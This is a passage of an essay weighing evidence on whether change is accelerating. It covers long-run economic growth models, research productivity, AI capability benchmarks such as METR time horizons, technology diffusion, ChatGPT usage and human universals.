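Roodman's own median date is 2047, with a 95 percent range of sixteen years either side. Part of the gap arises because 2 percent is roughly the growth rate of the richest countries, and the world economy grows faster. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7 percent a year, and at that rate the formula gives 50 years, or about 2069. The rest of the gap arises because the real economy has fallen well behind Roodman's curve, which is based on twelve thousand years of history and the present size of the economy. For output to reach infinity in 2047, the economy should have been growing at about 6.5 percent a year in 2019.

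The date at which projected growth reaches infinity depends on the sample. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), data going back a million years give 2041 or 2060, depending on whether the recent figures are ten-yearly or annual. The date varies much more when the forecast uses only one period of history. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, figures from the first five centuries CE point to a date between 1700 and 2000, those from 500 to 1000 point to about 2100, and those from 1300 to 1950 point to the late twentieth century.

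Earlier writers extrapolated to infinity too. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) recounts how Henry Adams based a law of acceleration on the doubling of coal output and predicted that thought itself would be progressing in "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures and announced, apparently joking, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

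Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. Inventions take time to spread, and that alone would prevent it. In one version of his model, he let the economy use up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, so output could shoot up or crash. This claim is weaker than a forecast of a date, and the arithmetic above is a good reason to prefer it.

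### A long curve or a few jumps

The curve depends heavily on figures from before 1500, which are the least reliable in the series. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel reports that, as far as he could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The best of the more recent archaeological data he looked at fitted a hyperbola rather poorly. Garfinkel accepts that growth sped up in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thinks this may have been a single transition from one kind of economy to another rather than part of a long trend. He therefore sees less reason to expect another explosion in growth.

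Output figures have an additional problem because they depend on guesses about incomes as well as population. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that incomes rose and fell with population. His series therefore shows income per person dipping between 1300 and 1400, the century of the Black Death, but historians think that European survivors became richer.

He tested whether errors of this kind matter by multiplying or dividing all the output figures by an amount that grew with their uncertainty, up to a factor of almost three for the oldest. B stayed between 0.49 and 0.62, and the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. This is reassuring about errors that all run in the same direction, but less so about a mistake at one particular date, which could create or hide an acceleration.

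In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano noted that the apparent speed-up between antiquity and the Middle Ages depends on the population estimate for the year 1, and that an error there by a factor of 1.5 could account for it. He therefore stopped using the speed-up as evidence, but he still preferred a model of continuous acceleration to one with three separate eras of steady growth, for two reasons. The three-era model has more parameters to adjust, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. It also fits badly after 1500, the only period with decent data, because growth kept speeding up for centuries.

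Christiano's second point is weaker than it looks, because a single transition that took three hundred years would also look like steady acceleration while it was happening. Roodman's own results also partly support Garfinkel. When he fitted the model only to data from before 1820 and simulated forward, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. In the same test, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. As Roodman acknowledges, three such results in a row suggest that the nineteenth century departed from the earlier pattern of growth.

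For the future, whether B is above zero matters more than whether it is 0.55. Any positive B gives a finite date, but a small B puts that date far off. If B is 0.1 and growth is 2 percent, the formula gives 500 years.

Robin Hanson, who disputed Vinge's wall in 1998, had begun modeling long-term economic growth that same year. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides history into three eras, each with a constant growth rate higher than the last. The hunting economy doubled about every 224,000 years and the farming economy about every 909. In Hanson's preferred version, the industrial economy has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, but it takes over from farming so gradually that it becomes the larger part of the total economy only around 2020. The model's average error was 1.7 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best simple hyperbola.

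Even if growth comes in jumps rather than along a smooth curve that runs to infinity, Hanson found that the next jump could be drastic. In each era, the economy grew more than a hundred times faster than in the one before. If that pattern held, the economy would double every week or two in the next era, which could well begin within a century. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, draws on this work in *A note on historical economic growth*, on his blog Cold Takes. He thinks his case for a possible explosion in growth this century would be somewhat weaker but still hold if the smooth curve turned out to be wrong.

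Hanson extrapolates from only two jumps between human economies, or three if the growth of animal brains over 550 million years counts as an earlier era. Since he wrote, the world economy has also not moved towards a doubling time of 6.3 years, which means growth of about 11 percent a year. His model does show that people who accept the step view can still be surprised. Someone in 1700 who knew only about farming economies could not have known when the next step was due.

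### Why growth stopped speeding up

The world's population grew fastest in 1968, at 2.1 percent a year, and the rate had fallen by about half by 2020. Earlier, disasters had interrupted growth, with the Mongol conquests and the Black Death in the thirteenth and fourteenth centuries, and the Thirty Years War and the fall of the Ming dynasty in the seventeenth. Kremer points out that the recent slowdown happened instead because people became richer and had fewer children.

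This breaks one link in his loop. More people still have more ideas, and more ideas still raise output, but more output no longer leads to more people. People spend the extra income on cars, houses and medical care instead.

The economist Charles Jones's variant of the model, which Kremer discusses, assumes that each new idea adds proportionally less to technology than the last. A constant number of inventors would then produce slower and slower percentage growth, so steady growth requires the number of inventors to keep rising. In the long run, the growth rate of technology in this model is proportional to the growth rate of population, so halving population growth eventually halves technological growth.

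Countries can delay this by sending more people to university and hiring more of them as researchers. That works for a long time, but the share of people who work in research can't rise for ever.

Population explains the timing of the break well, but it fits the American record less well. Output per person in the United States has grown at a remarkably steady rate of about 1.7 percent a year since 1820, while, as Roodman notes, American population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year to 0.7 percent. Ideas cross borders, so American growth never depended only on American inventors, and world population growth was speeding up for most of that time. Still, the United States was at or near the technological frontier for much of the period, and its income per person has not accelerated for two hundred years. Much of the later acceleration in world output came from population growth and from poorer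 countries catching up.

Since 1990, world output has repeatedly been low compared with Roodman's simulations. He leaves open whether this is a permanent change or a pause of about a century, and earlier pauses in the record ended. If machines could do research, output could once again buy more researchers, which is why people who expect a new acceleration usually expect AI to cause it.

### Why even the present rate cannot last

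Steady growth may be a cautious assumption for the next few decades, but it can't continue for thousands of years. Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that an economy growing by 2 percent a year, which doubles about every 35 years, would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Nobody could leave our galaxy in that time without travelling faster than light, and the galaxy probably has fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

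People can get more value from the same atoms, as they did when they learned to make computer chips from sand. Karnofsky grants that an economy that keeps growing this way is imaginable. But it would need a transformation far greater than any in human history, so even this defence of steady growth leads to a world that nobody would recognise. Energy sets a tighter limit. According to a similar calculation he cites, energy use growing by 2.3 percent a year would reach the output of every star in the galaxy within about 2,500 years.

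Faster growth would hit the limits sooner. If the economy doubled every year, growth could continue for at most about 250 years, and if it doubled every month, for about 20. Growth at today's pace or above is therefore temporary, and it will end in a slowdown, a collapse, or a burst of faster growth followed by one of those. We can't tell from this arithmetic which will come first, and growth could continue at 2 percent for many more generations before reaching the limits.

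### What each researcher produces

Economies can also grow by accumulating capital, trading more or improving their institutions, but each brings smaller gains the further it goes, so growth can keep its pace only through invention. The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, started his prize lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), from this problem of diminishing returns.

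In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured how much progress each researcher produces. They found that keeping up Moore's law took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, research effort had risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity grew no faster. They estimated that research effort must grow by about 3 percent to raise productivity by 1 percent. Drug development shows a similar pattern, known as Eroom's law ("Moore" spelled backwards), in which the number of new drugs that regulators approved per billion dollars of research spending halved about every nine years from 1950.

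This is strong evidence that a researcher's work now raises productivity by a smaller percentage than it used to. It is much weaker evidence that invention as a whole has slowed, because there are so many more researchers. The blog The Roots of Progress adds that output per researcher has been falling for as long as anyone can tell, even when economic growth was at its fastest. Galileo only had to build a telescope, for example, whereas astronomers now need gravitational-wave detectors. Because output per researcher was also falling during the boom, that decline can't explain the slowdown by itself.

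In Roodman's model, with his illustrative settings, explosive growth ends only if ideas get harder to find and population also stops rising with output. He uses a number, φ, for the effect of past discoveries on the next one. At zero they have no effect, and below zero each discovery makes the next one harder. If population rises with output, growth explodes as long as φ is above −9. He reckons that Bloom's results imply a value of about −3, so harder ideas alone would not stop the acceleration. If population no longer responds to output, the threshold rises to about −1.6, and growth does not explode at −3. The need for both changes fits the timing of the break around 1960, though the exact thresholds mean little because the settings are only examples.

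### Whether the great inventions are behind us

The economist Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the century from 1870 to 1970 was unique. American homes acquired electric light, running water and indoor toilets, and people went from travelling by horse to travelling by jet. He argued that changes like these can happen only once. He also measured total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. After 1970 it grew at barely a third of its 1920–1970 rate. This agrees with McCarthy's impression that daily life changed most between 1890 and 1930. Gordon's evidence covers only the United States, and productivity statistics don't measure well the value of products unlike any that existed before.

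In *Additive Growth* (2023), the economist Thomas Philippon questions whether productivity ever grew exponentially. In his data, it rises each year by roughly the same amount, not the same percentage, like the "steady" column in the earlier table of growth curves. That yearly amount stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds the same pattern across countries and periods, and shows that professional forecasts fit it too. If this is right, growth accelerated in three bursts, the last almost a century ago, and the percentage growth rate slowly falls between bursts because equal amounts are added to a growing total.

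Productivity is an indirect measure of invention, so other researchers have studied patents directly. In *Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (2021), Bryan Kelly and colleagues compared the wording of American patents since 1840. They counted a patent as a breakthrough if it was unlike earlier patents but similar to later ones, which suggests that later inventions followed from it. Breakthroughs came in waves, dominated by electricity and transport in the 1880s, chemicals and electricity in the 1920s and 1930s, and computers and communications after 1980. The last wave is hard to reconcile with Gordon's account because it falls in his slow period. Perhaps the computer wave was real but changed fewer parts of the economy. A patent's wording can show that others followed it, but it doesn't measure how much the invention improved people's lives.

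In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk studied 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They scored a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing its own references, as if it had made those references unnecessary. The average score fell steeply, and for papers it fell by more than 90 percent between 1945 and 2010.

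Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the decline in average disruptiveness scores comes from bad records. A paper with no listed references automatically gets the highest possible score, and old database entries often lack their references. When Holst's group removed these cases, most of the decline disappeared. Park's group replied that the decline remains after accounting for them. Until that dispute is settled, the average score is poor evidence of a slowdown. Park's group also found that the absolute number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the number of scientists grew, which indicates neither a collapse nor an acceleration.

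Mokyr rejects the metaphor behind much of this pessimism, that inventors have already picked the low-hanging fruit. He replies that science builds taller ladders, that the best fruit may be near the top, and that the tree is still growing. His argument relies on another feedback loop, between science and its instruments. In the seventeenth century, Torricelli's discovery of atmospheric pressure and von Guericke's vacuum pump led to the steam engine. Better microscopes in the nineteenth century let biologists see bacteria clearly. X-ray crystallography helped reveal the structure of DNA and has contributed to more than twenty Nobel prizes. In the published text of the lecture, quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, Mokyr adds the laser, which physicists used to detect gravitational waves and archaeologists use for surveying.

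These examples show that new tools can reopen a field that looked exhausted. They don't show how often this happens, because Mokyr chose only successes. They also don't contradict Bloom. More powerful tools take more work to build, so research could keep producing excellent results while each one requires more people. Mokyr isn't sure that progress will continue, and he worries more about politics and institutions than about a shortage of discoveries.

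### S-curves and the trouble with early data

The physicist Theodore Modis accepts that change sped up for a very long time but denies that this will continue. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he gathered thirteen lists of turning points, from the Big Bang to the present, and fitted an exponential and an S-curve to the shrinking gaps between them. He preferred the S-curve, on which the rate of change has already peaked and will now decline. Kurzweil, who expects new S-curves to keep replacing old ones, used a similar list to argue for a singularity in the 2040s.

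The two men could fit such different curves to similar data because an S-curve looks almost exponential at first, as in the earlier table. Its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the limit it has reached. At 1 percent of the limit, growth is 1 percent slower than at the start, and at 10 percent it is 10 percent slower. Few historical series are accurate enough to reveal such a small difference. Doubling the assumed limit would hardly change the early part of the curve, but it would double the forecast for the later part.

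World population shows how suddenly a limit can appear. Von Foerster's hyperbola fitted two thousand years of data very well, but the growth rate peaked eight years after he published it. The coming slowdown was not visible in his curve because its cause, rich people choosing smaller families, had barely begun to affect the world total.

Kurzweil's expectation that a new curve will always follow fits computing better than aviation. Aviation went from the first aeroplanes to the jumbo jet and the Moon landing in less than seventy years, and Roodman notes that the following half-century brought nothing comparable. Fisher and Severini argue that disagreements over the long-run path of technology rest largely on beliefs about history rather than technical facts. That seems right for this dispute, since whether someone expects another curve depends on whether they take computing or aviation as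 typical.

The lists of turning points are also weak data. Writers of history give more space to recent events, partly because they know more about them. Karnofsky cites Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery*, which begins four million years ago but covers the years after 1500 in 553 of its 654 pages. He thinks the clustering of events in recent centuries is mostly real but admits that such books may favour the recent past. A list written in 1700 would presumably have clustered in the years leading up to 1700.

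Change has therefore been faster in the past three centuries than in earlier history, but by most broad measures the pace is no longer increasing. The exceptions are particular technologies, especially computing, and some of these have improved fast enough to make the whole world seem to be speeding up.

| Measure | When it accelerated | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| World population (Kremer) | From 10,000 BCE to the 1960s, with doubtful data before 1500 | Growth rate fell by about half |
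| Gross world product (Roodman) | From 10,000 BCE to about 1960, with the same doubts | Growth fell behind the long-run curve, most clearly after 1990 |
| US output per person (Roodman) | Not since 1820 | Steady at about 1.7 percent a year |
| Productivity, in yearly additions (Philippon) | In steps around 1650, 1830 and 1930 | Equal additions, so slowly falling percentage growth |
| US total factor productivity (Gordon) | Fastest from 1920 to 1970 | About a third of that rate |
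| Breakthrough patents (Kelly and colleagues) | In waves: the 1880s, the 1920s and 1930s, and after 1980 | No steady upward trend |
| US productivity growth per unit of research effort (Bloom and colleagues) | Not since the 1930s | Falling throughout |
| Disruptiveness of the average paper (Park and colleagues) | Not since 1945 | Steep fall or little change, depending on how researchers treat missing references |
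| Computing speed per dollar (Kurzweil) | From 1910 to 2000 | His series ends there |

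## How fast AI improves, spreads and enters daily life

Computing was the main exception to the slowdown, and when people now say everything is speeding up, they usually have AI in mind. The data on AI cover only a few years, but they are much better than the population estimates for 10,000 BCE.

### A test for acceleration

The most careful check of whether AI progress has sped up is *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. It uses four measures of ability: an index that combines many standard tests, an index of mathematics tests, the time horizon (how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time), and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models solve by writing code.

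The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. They fitted each curve to the early data only, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added the next result and repeated the test. Testing each curve on later data matters because a flexible curve can fit almost any set of points used to draw it, which was part of the problem with the S-curves and hyperbolas fitted to world history.

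On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for older models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Companies began releasing reasoning models in 2024. These models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the older ones. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that companies have not trained their models for. There was also only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

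AI progress accelerated, at least in programming and mathematics, which dominate the three measures. Models are easy to train in these fields because computers can check most answers, so progress elsewhere may have been slower.

The test is weaker evidence about the shape of the acceleration. Two straight lines, which mean that progress sped up once and then held its new speed, predicted only slightly better than several curves that keep bending upwards. Hanson's jumps and Roodman's smooth curve differ in the same way, but over twelve thousand years of data rather than four.

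More recent figures suggest a second acceleration. OpenAI has published results for 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code, using log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. The faster rate is based on less than a year of models from one company. The improvement is in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text, so it probably has a different cause from the first acceleration, which came from reasoning methods.

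### From one hour to 27

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025). The best models then had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours by November 2026, with the horizon doubling about every 3.6 months.

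Doubling every 3.6 months means the horizon is growing about tenfold a year. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019, or a little over threefold growth a year. Growth has therefore accelerated in the strict sense that the percentage rate itself has risen. The endpoints imply slightly slower growth, since going from one hour to 27 in twenty months takes 4.75 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. But METR changed its tasks in between, so the difference may not mean much.

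A 27-hour horizon means that a model has an estimated 50 percent chance of completing a task that takes people 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours measure how hard a task is for people, not how long the model works alone, and that models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and records how long the successful attempts take. For the others, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises, and the horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

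A model's success can vary widely among tasks of similar length, which a single horizon figure doesn't show. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a computer can score. The people in the comparison have not worked on the project before, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time. The measure leaves out most of an ordinary working day, such as negotiating with colleagues or finding out what a client really wants.

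The long tasks are the hardest to calibrate. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much such uncertainty matters. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10 percent. So the 27-hour horizon could easily be 12 or 60 hours, but the trend is fairly solid. The trend could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, because the times for those tasks would then be too short.

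Equal multiples of task length don't always mean equal increases in difficulty for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people two minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking thirty. AI that improved steadily would therefore have passed through that range quickly, which would have appeared on the chart as a burst of progress. Above thirty minutes, the relation between task length and difficulty is close to regular, so this can't explain the climb from one hour to 27 hours.

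Outside software, AI improved fastest in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract games whose rules and aims the player has to discover by playing. People can solve all the games, but the leading models scored below 1 percent when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7 percent on the standard setup and 99.9 percent on one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next. It used fewer actions than the median person tested on 96 percent of levels. Its successor reached 100 percent in November, also on the setup that preserved reasoning.

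The foundation designed these games to make memorised knowledge of little use, so the result is hard to dismiss as the product of familiar questions. But the games still have definite solutions. The same model's scores also differed by 37 points between two setups, which shows how much a score depends on the software around the model.

### The same models on real work

METR's November tests also included some work that no computer can mark, such as designing a test of AI systems good enough for METR to use. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that no model produced one. METR's staff rated the best attempt, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier they had rated every model clearly below it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office and similarly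 found that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) estimated the length of task that AI models complete 80 percent of the time in real research work. Using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI, he arrived at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times longer. His comparison is rough, because the longer figures are extrapolations and nobody knows how often a person would have succeeded at the same assignments, some of which may have been impossible.

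According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's agents (models that carry out multi-step work on a computer) completed 46 percent of delegated tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. On this work, agents succeed half the time only on tasks of no more than about three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure. But doubling the task length lowers the success rate by only 11 points, so length evidently doesn't cause most of the failures. Vague instructions, missing context and poor judgment would all produce this pattern, since they can ruin a short task as easily as a long one. If these are the causes, the ability to complete longer, well-defined tasks is a poor guide to how reliably agents handle messier work.

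The improvement since March is still large, though OpenAI acknowledges that some of it may have come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

### How quickly technologies spread

A technology changes daily life only after people adopt it, and for most of modern history that took generations. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated when 15 technologies reached each of 166 countries. The average lag after invention was 45 years, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

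Economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency for patents and copyright, compared how quickly 31 technologies spread in 139 countries. *Does technology spread faster than ever before?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) reports that steamships took 117 years to spread around the world, passenger railways 77, the telegraph and telephone about 50, and 4G mobile networks two.

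New technologies clearly spread faster than they used to, but this comparison exaggerates the difference. It includes only recent technologies that have already spread, so it leaves out any that will take a century. 4G was also an upgrade that phone companies sold to existing customers and often installed on existing masts, whereas railway companies had to start by acquiring land. Fink and colleagues similarly note that digital products in general rely on infrastructure that somebody else has already built. They add that ChatGPT had 500 million users "within months of its launch". OpenAI announced 500 million weekly users in March 2025, 28 months after the launch, though this was still faster than the spread of any railway.

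Much of the disagreement about how fast AI is spreading comes from counting three different things as adoption. First use is the easiest to achieve and to count, because anyone with a browser can try a chatbot in a minute. Regular use takes longer, because people have to find a task the tool does well enough that they keep using it. In the last stage, people reorganise work by changing who does what because of the tool. Most of the economic benefit of earlier technologies came from this reorganisation.

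Factory electrification is the standard example of a technology whose main benefits took decades to arrive, thanks largely to the economic historian Paul David. In the late nineteenth century, owners replaced the central steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. This saved some fuel, but the big gains came mostly in the 1920s, when electric power was about forty years old and engineers had given each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the factory around the flow of materials.

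AI companies have gone furthest in reorganising work around AI. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who run coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, while people still set priorities and judge the results. The Rundown AI reports that the agents' running time per researcher had increased elevenfold by October, to the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays every day.

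The results have grown far less than the activity. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before on clearly defined tasks, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. The assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

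METR also ran a pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), which randomly assigned people to a newer or an older Claude model and gave them eight hours to make a piece of training software run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. That is a large difference between models released only months apart, though it was measured on a single task of the kind AI does best.

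Even in the places with the most AI, then, progress seems to have roughly doubled while the use of agents rose by a factor of ten or so. (The two figures come from different companies, so the comparison is loose.)

### Fast models and ordinary productivity

Any effect of AI on the American economy as a whole is hard to see. Output per hour has grown by about 2 percent a year on average since the Second World War, and a tool that was transforming work across the economy would push growth well above that. Total output is currently a poor measure of such a change, because building a data centre adds to that year's output even if the AI inside it never makes anyone more productive.

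METR's horizon grows tenfold a year, while output per hour normally grows about 2%. One explanation is that the productivity gains are still to come. Most organisations have had useful agents for a year or two at most. If electricity is any guide, they are still fitting agents into old ways of working, much as factories first connected electric motors to their existing drive shafts. Computers also took time to raise productivity. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that he could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

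The other explanation is that the effects are small. Suppose AI halves the time needed for tasks that take up a tenth of someone's working hours. That person saves 5 percent of the day, and even an infinitely fast model could save no more than 10 percent unless it took over other tasks too. If a quarter of workers benefit this much, national output per hour rises by about 1.25 percent. Spread over three years, that is 0.4 percentage points a year, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how impressive tools can have modest effects. The weak results on judgment-heavy work support this explanation because they suggest that the remaining tasks will be harder to hand over.

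AI's effects on productivity may be late, or they may be small. Current statistics roughly fit both explanations, but the two predict different things for the next few years. If the effects are late, the firms that have reorganised most around AI should pull ahead of their competitors, and national productivity growth should then rise. If the effects are small, gains will level off even among the heaviest users. The comparison with electricity calls for some caution, because people remember the technologies that eventually succeeded, and supporters of any disappointing invention can always say that its effects are late.

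As McCarthy would have expected, the figures show that AI models can improve faster than daily life changes.

### What people want from a chatbot

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji and colleagues, 2025), by OpenAI and academic economists, is the largest study of everyday use. The researchers used software to classify a large sample of messages so that no one on the team had to read them. By July 2025, ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, who sent about 18 billion messages a week. More than 70 percent of messages were unrelated to paid work, up from about 50 percent a year earlier.

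Nearly four fifths of the conversations in the study were about practical guidance, information or writing. Programming made up only 4.2 percent of messages, but the study covered consumer accounts, and professional programmers often use other products.

Companionship seems to be a small part of what chatbots do, but a fairly common experience among young people. In these data, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of the 18 billion weekly messages, or about 340 million, and games and role play for 0.4 percent. The study leaves out apps sold specifically as companions, and it measures shares of messages rather than of people. When the charity Common Sense Media surveyed American teenagers in 2025, 72 percent had tried an AI companion at least once, and about a third had used one for social interaction or relationships.

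Most of this fits the constancy argument. People have always asked better-informed neighbours for advice, and those who couldn't write well used to pay scribes. Chatbots made such help cheap and available at any hour, which may greatly change how people live without changing what they want.

Companionship is a harder case, especially for Pinker, who expected people to go on wanting to meet in person. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot because nobody else is awake doesn't contradict him, but someone who prefers the chatbot to friends who are willing to meet comes closer to doing so.

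The desire for an AI companion may be an old one. People have long turned to diaries, pets and prayer for a listener who would not judge them, interrupt or need anything in return. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, some users grieved as if for a friend, and the company restored access for paying customers within days. Grief is ancient, but people had never before felt it on this scale for a discontinued software product.

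Any want can seem old if it is described generally enough. "Wanting company" covers marriage, gossip and GPT-4o, and if no behaviour could contradict the claim that a want is old, the claim gives a forecaster no information. A fair test would count a want as new if people pursued it for its own sake, kept pursuing it when the older satisfactions were freely available, and could not explain it to someone from 1900 as a better way of getting something that person already wanted. Asking AI for a recipe fails this test. A preference for artificial friends over human ones might pass if it proved common and lasting. Surveys so far count how many people use AI companions and how often. To apply the test, researchers would need to know what those people would choose if good human company were just as easy to find.

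## What historical records show about daily life and society

Historians can establish what people in the past did more easily than what they wanted, which has to be inferred. Court rolls, parish registers, city walls and, more recently, time diaries all provide evidence of behaviour. If human nature keeps societies recognisable, some of this behaviour should have stayed much the same while technology changed.

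### What all peoples have in common

Donald Brown, an American anthropologist, compiled the best-known list of things that all peoples share. In *HUMAN UNIVERSALS (1991)*, Brown (2017) recalls that he began as a typical relativist and changed his mind partly because he lost a bet with a colleague about whether some sex differences in sexual behaviour are universal. Other researchers also overturned several famous reports of exceptions to universals in the early 1980s. These included Margaret Mead's claim that Samoan adolescents were free of stress and the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf's claim that the Hopi of Arizona had no sense of time.

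Brown collected the features of human societies that seemed to have no exceptions, or very few, and presented them in 1991 as an account of an imaginary tribe, the Universal People. Pinker later reprinted a version of the list, *Human Universals* (Brown, 2002), which includes attachment, baby talk, false beliefs and beliefs about death. *Human universals, human nature & human culture* (Brown, 2004) also lists gossip, revenge, body adornment, play, the family and a preference for one's own group as universals.

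Nobody can examine every society, and Brown admits that in most cases the sampling has not been rigorous. He would now reconsider counting the Oedipus complex as a universal. But he thinks even two societies can be informative if they are different enough. In the 1930s, Australian prospectors filmed their first meeting with people in an isolated valley in highland New Guinea, and the two groups had a lot in common that neither could easily have borrowed from the other.

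The list of universals compares peoples more than periods, but it still bears on the constancy argument because those peoples range from foragers with stone tools to citizens of industrial states. If all of them gossip and take revenge, then no technology so far has ended either. The list doesn't show how common each behavior is, so aggression counts as a universal whether a society has one murder a year or a thousand.

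### An hour of travel a day

In *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior* (1994), the physicist Cesare Marchetti argued that people everywhere travel for about an hour a day on average, whatever their means of transport. He took the figure from Yacov Zahavi's fieldwork at the World Bank and attributed it to instinct, arguing that a territorial animal wants a large range but is in danger while out in the open.

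Someone who walks at 5 kilometres an hour can go 2.5 kilometres from home and back in an hour. A circle of that radius covers about 20 square kilometres, close to the average territory of a Greek village. According to Marchetti, no large city before 1800 had walls more than 5 kilometres across. Berlin had a radius of 2.5 kilometres in 1800. It spread with horse trams, electric trams, underground trains and cars, until its radius was about 20 kilometres, or half an hour's drive at 40 kilometres an hour.

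No one measured how long Berliners spent travelling in 1800, however. Marchetti inferred it from the size of their city, and a city can be small for other reasons, such as the cost of its walls. Mokhtarian and Chen (2004), in *TTB or not TTB, that is the question*, reviewed more than two dozen studies that did measure travel time and concluded that it is not constant, except perhaps for very large groups. It varies with income, sex, employment, car ownership and neighbourhood density. Many surveys had also left out walking, which took up 30 to 40 percent of British travel time in the 1970s. *Exploring universal patterns in human home-work commuting from mobile phone data* (2013) compared commuters in Portugal, Ivory Coast, Saudi Arabia and Boston. Within each place, typical commuting times did not depend on distance, but they differed between places.

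The broadest test is *Energy use per hour is key determinant of future transport energy consumption* (Hunter-Batal, Fajzel and colleagues, 2025), which combined surveys from 43 countries with more than half the world's people and included the working time of drivers and pilots. People travelled for an average of 1.3 hours a day, with no significant trend between poor and rich countries. National averages ranged from 0.8 hours in Morocco to 1.8 in South Korea. The researchers say this is "not a universal constant" and suggest a looser mechanism than Marchetti's, in which tiredness and frustration discourage long journeys, while the wish to get out of the house keeps people from giving up travel altogether.

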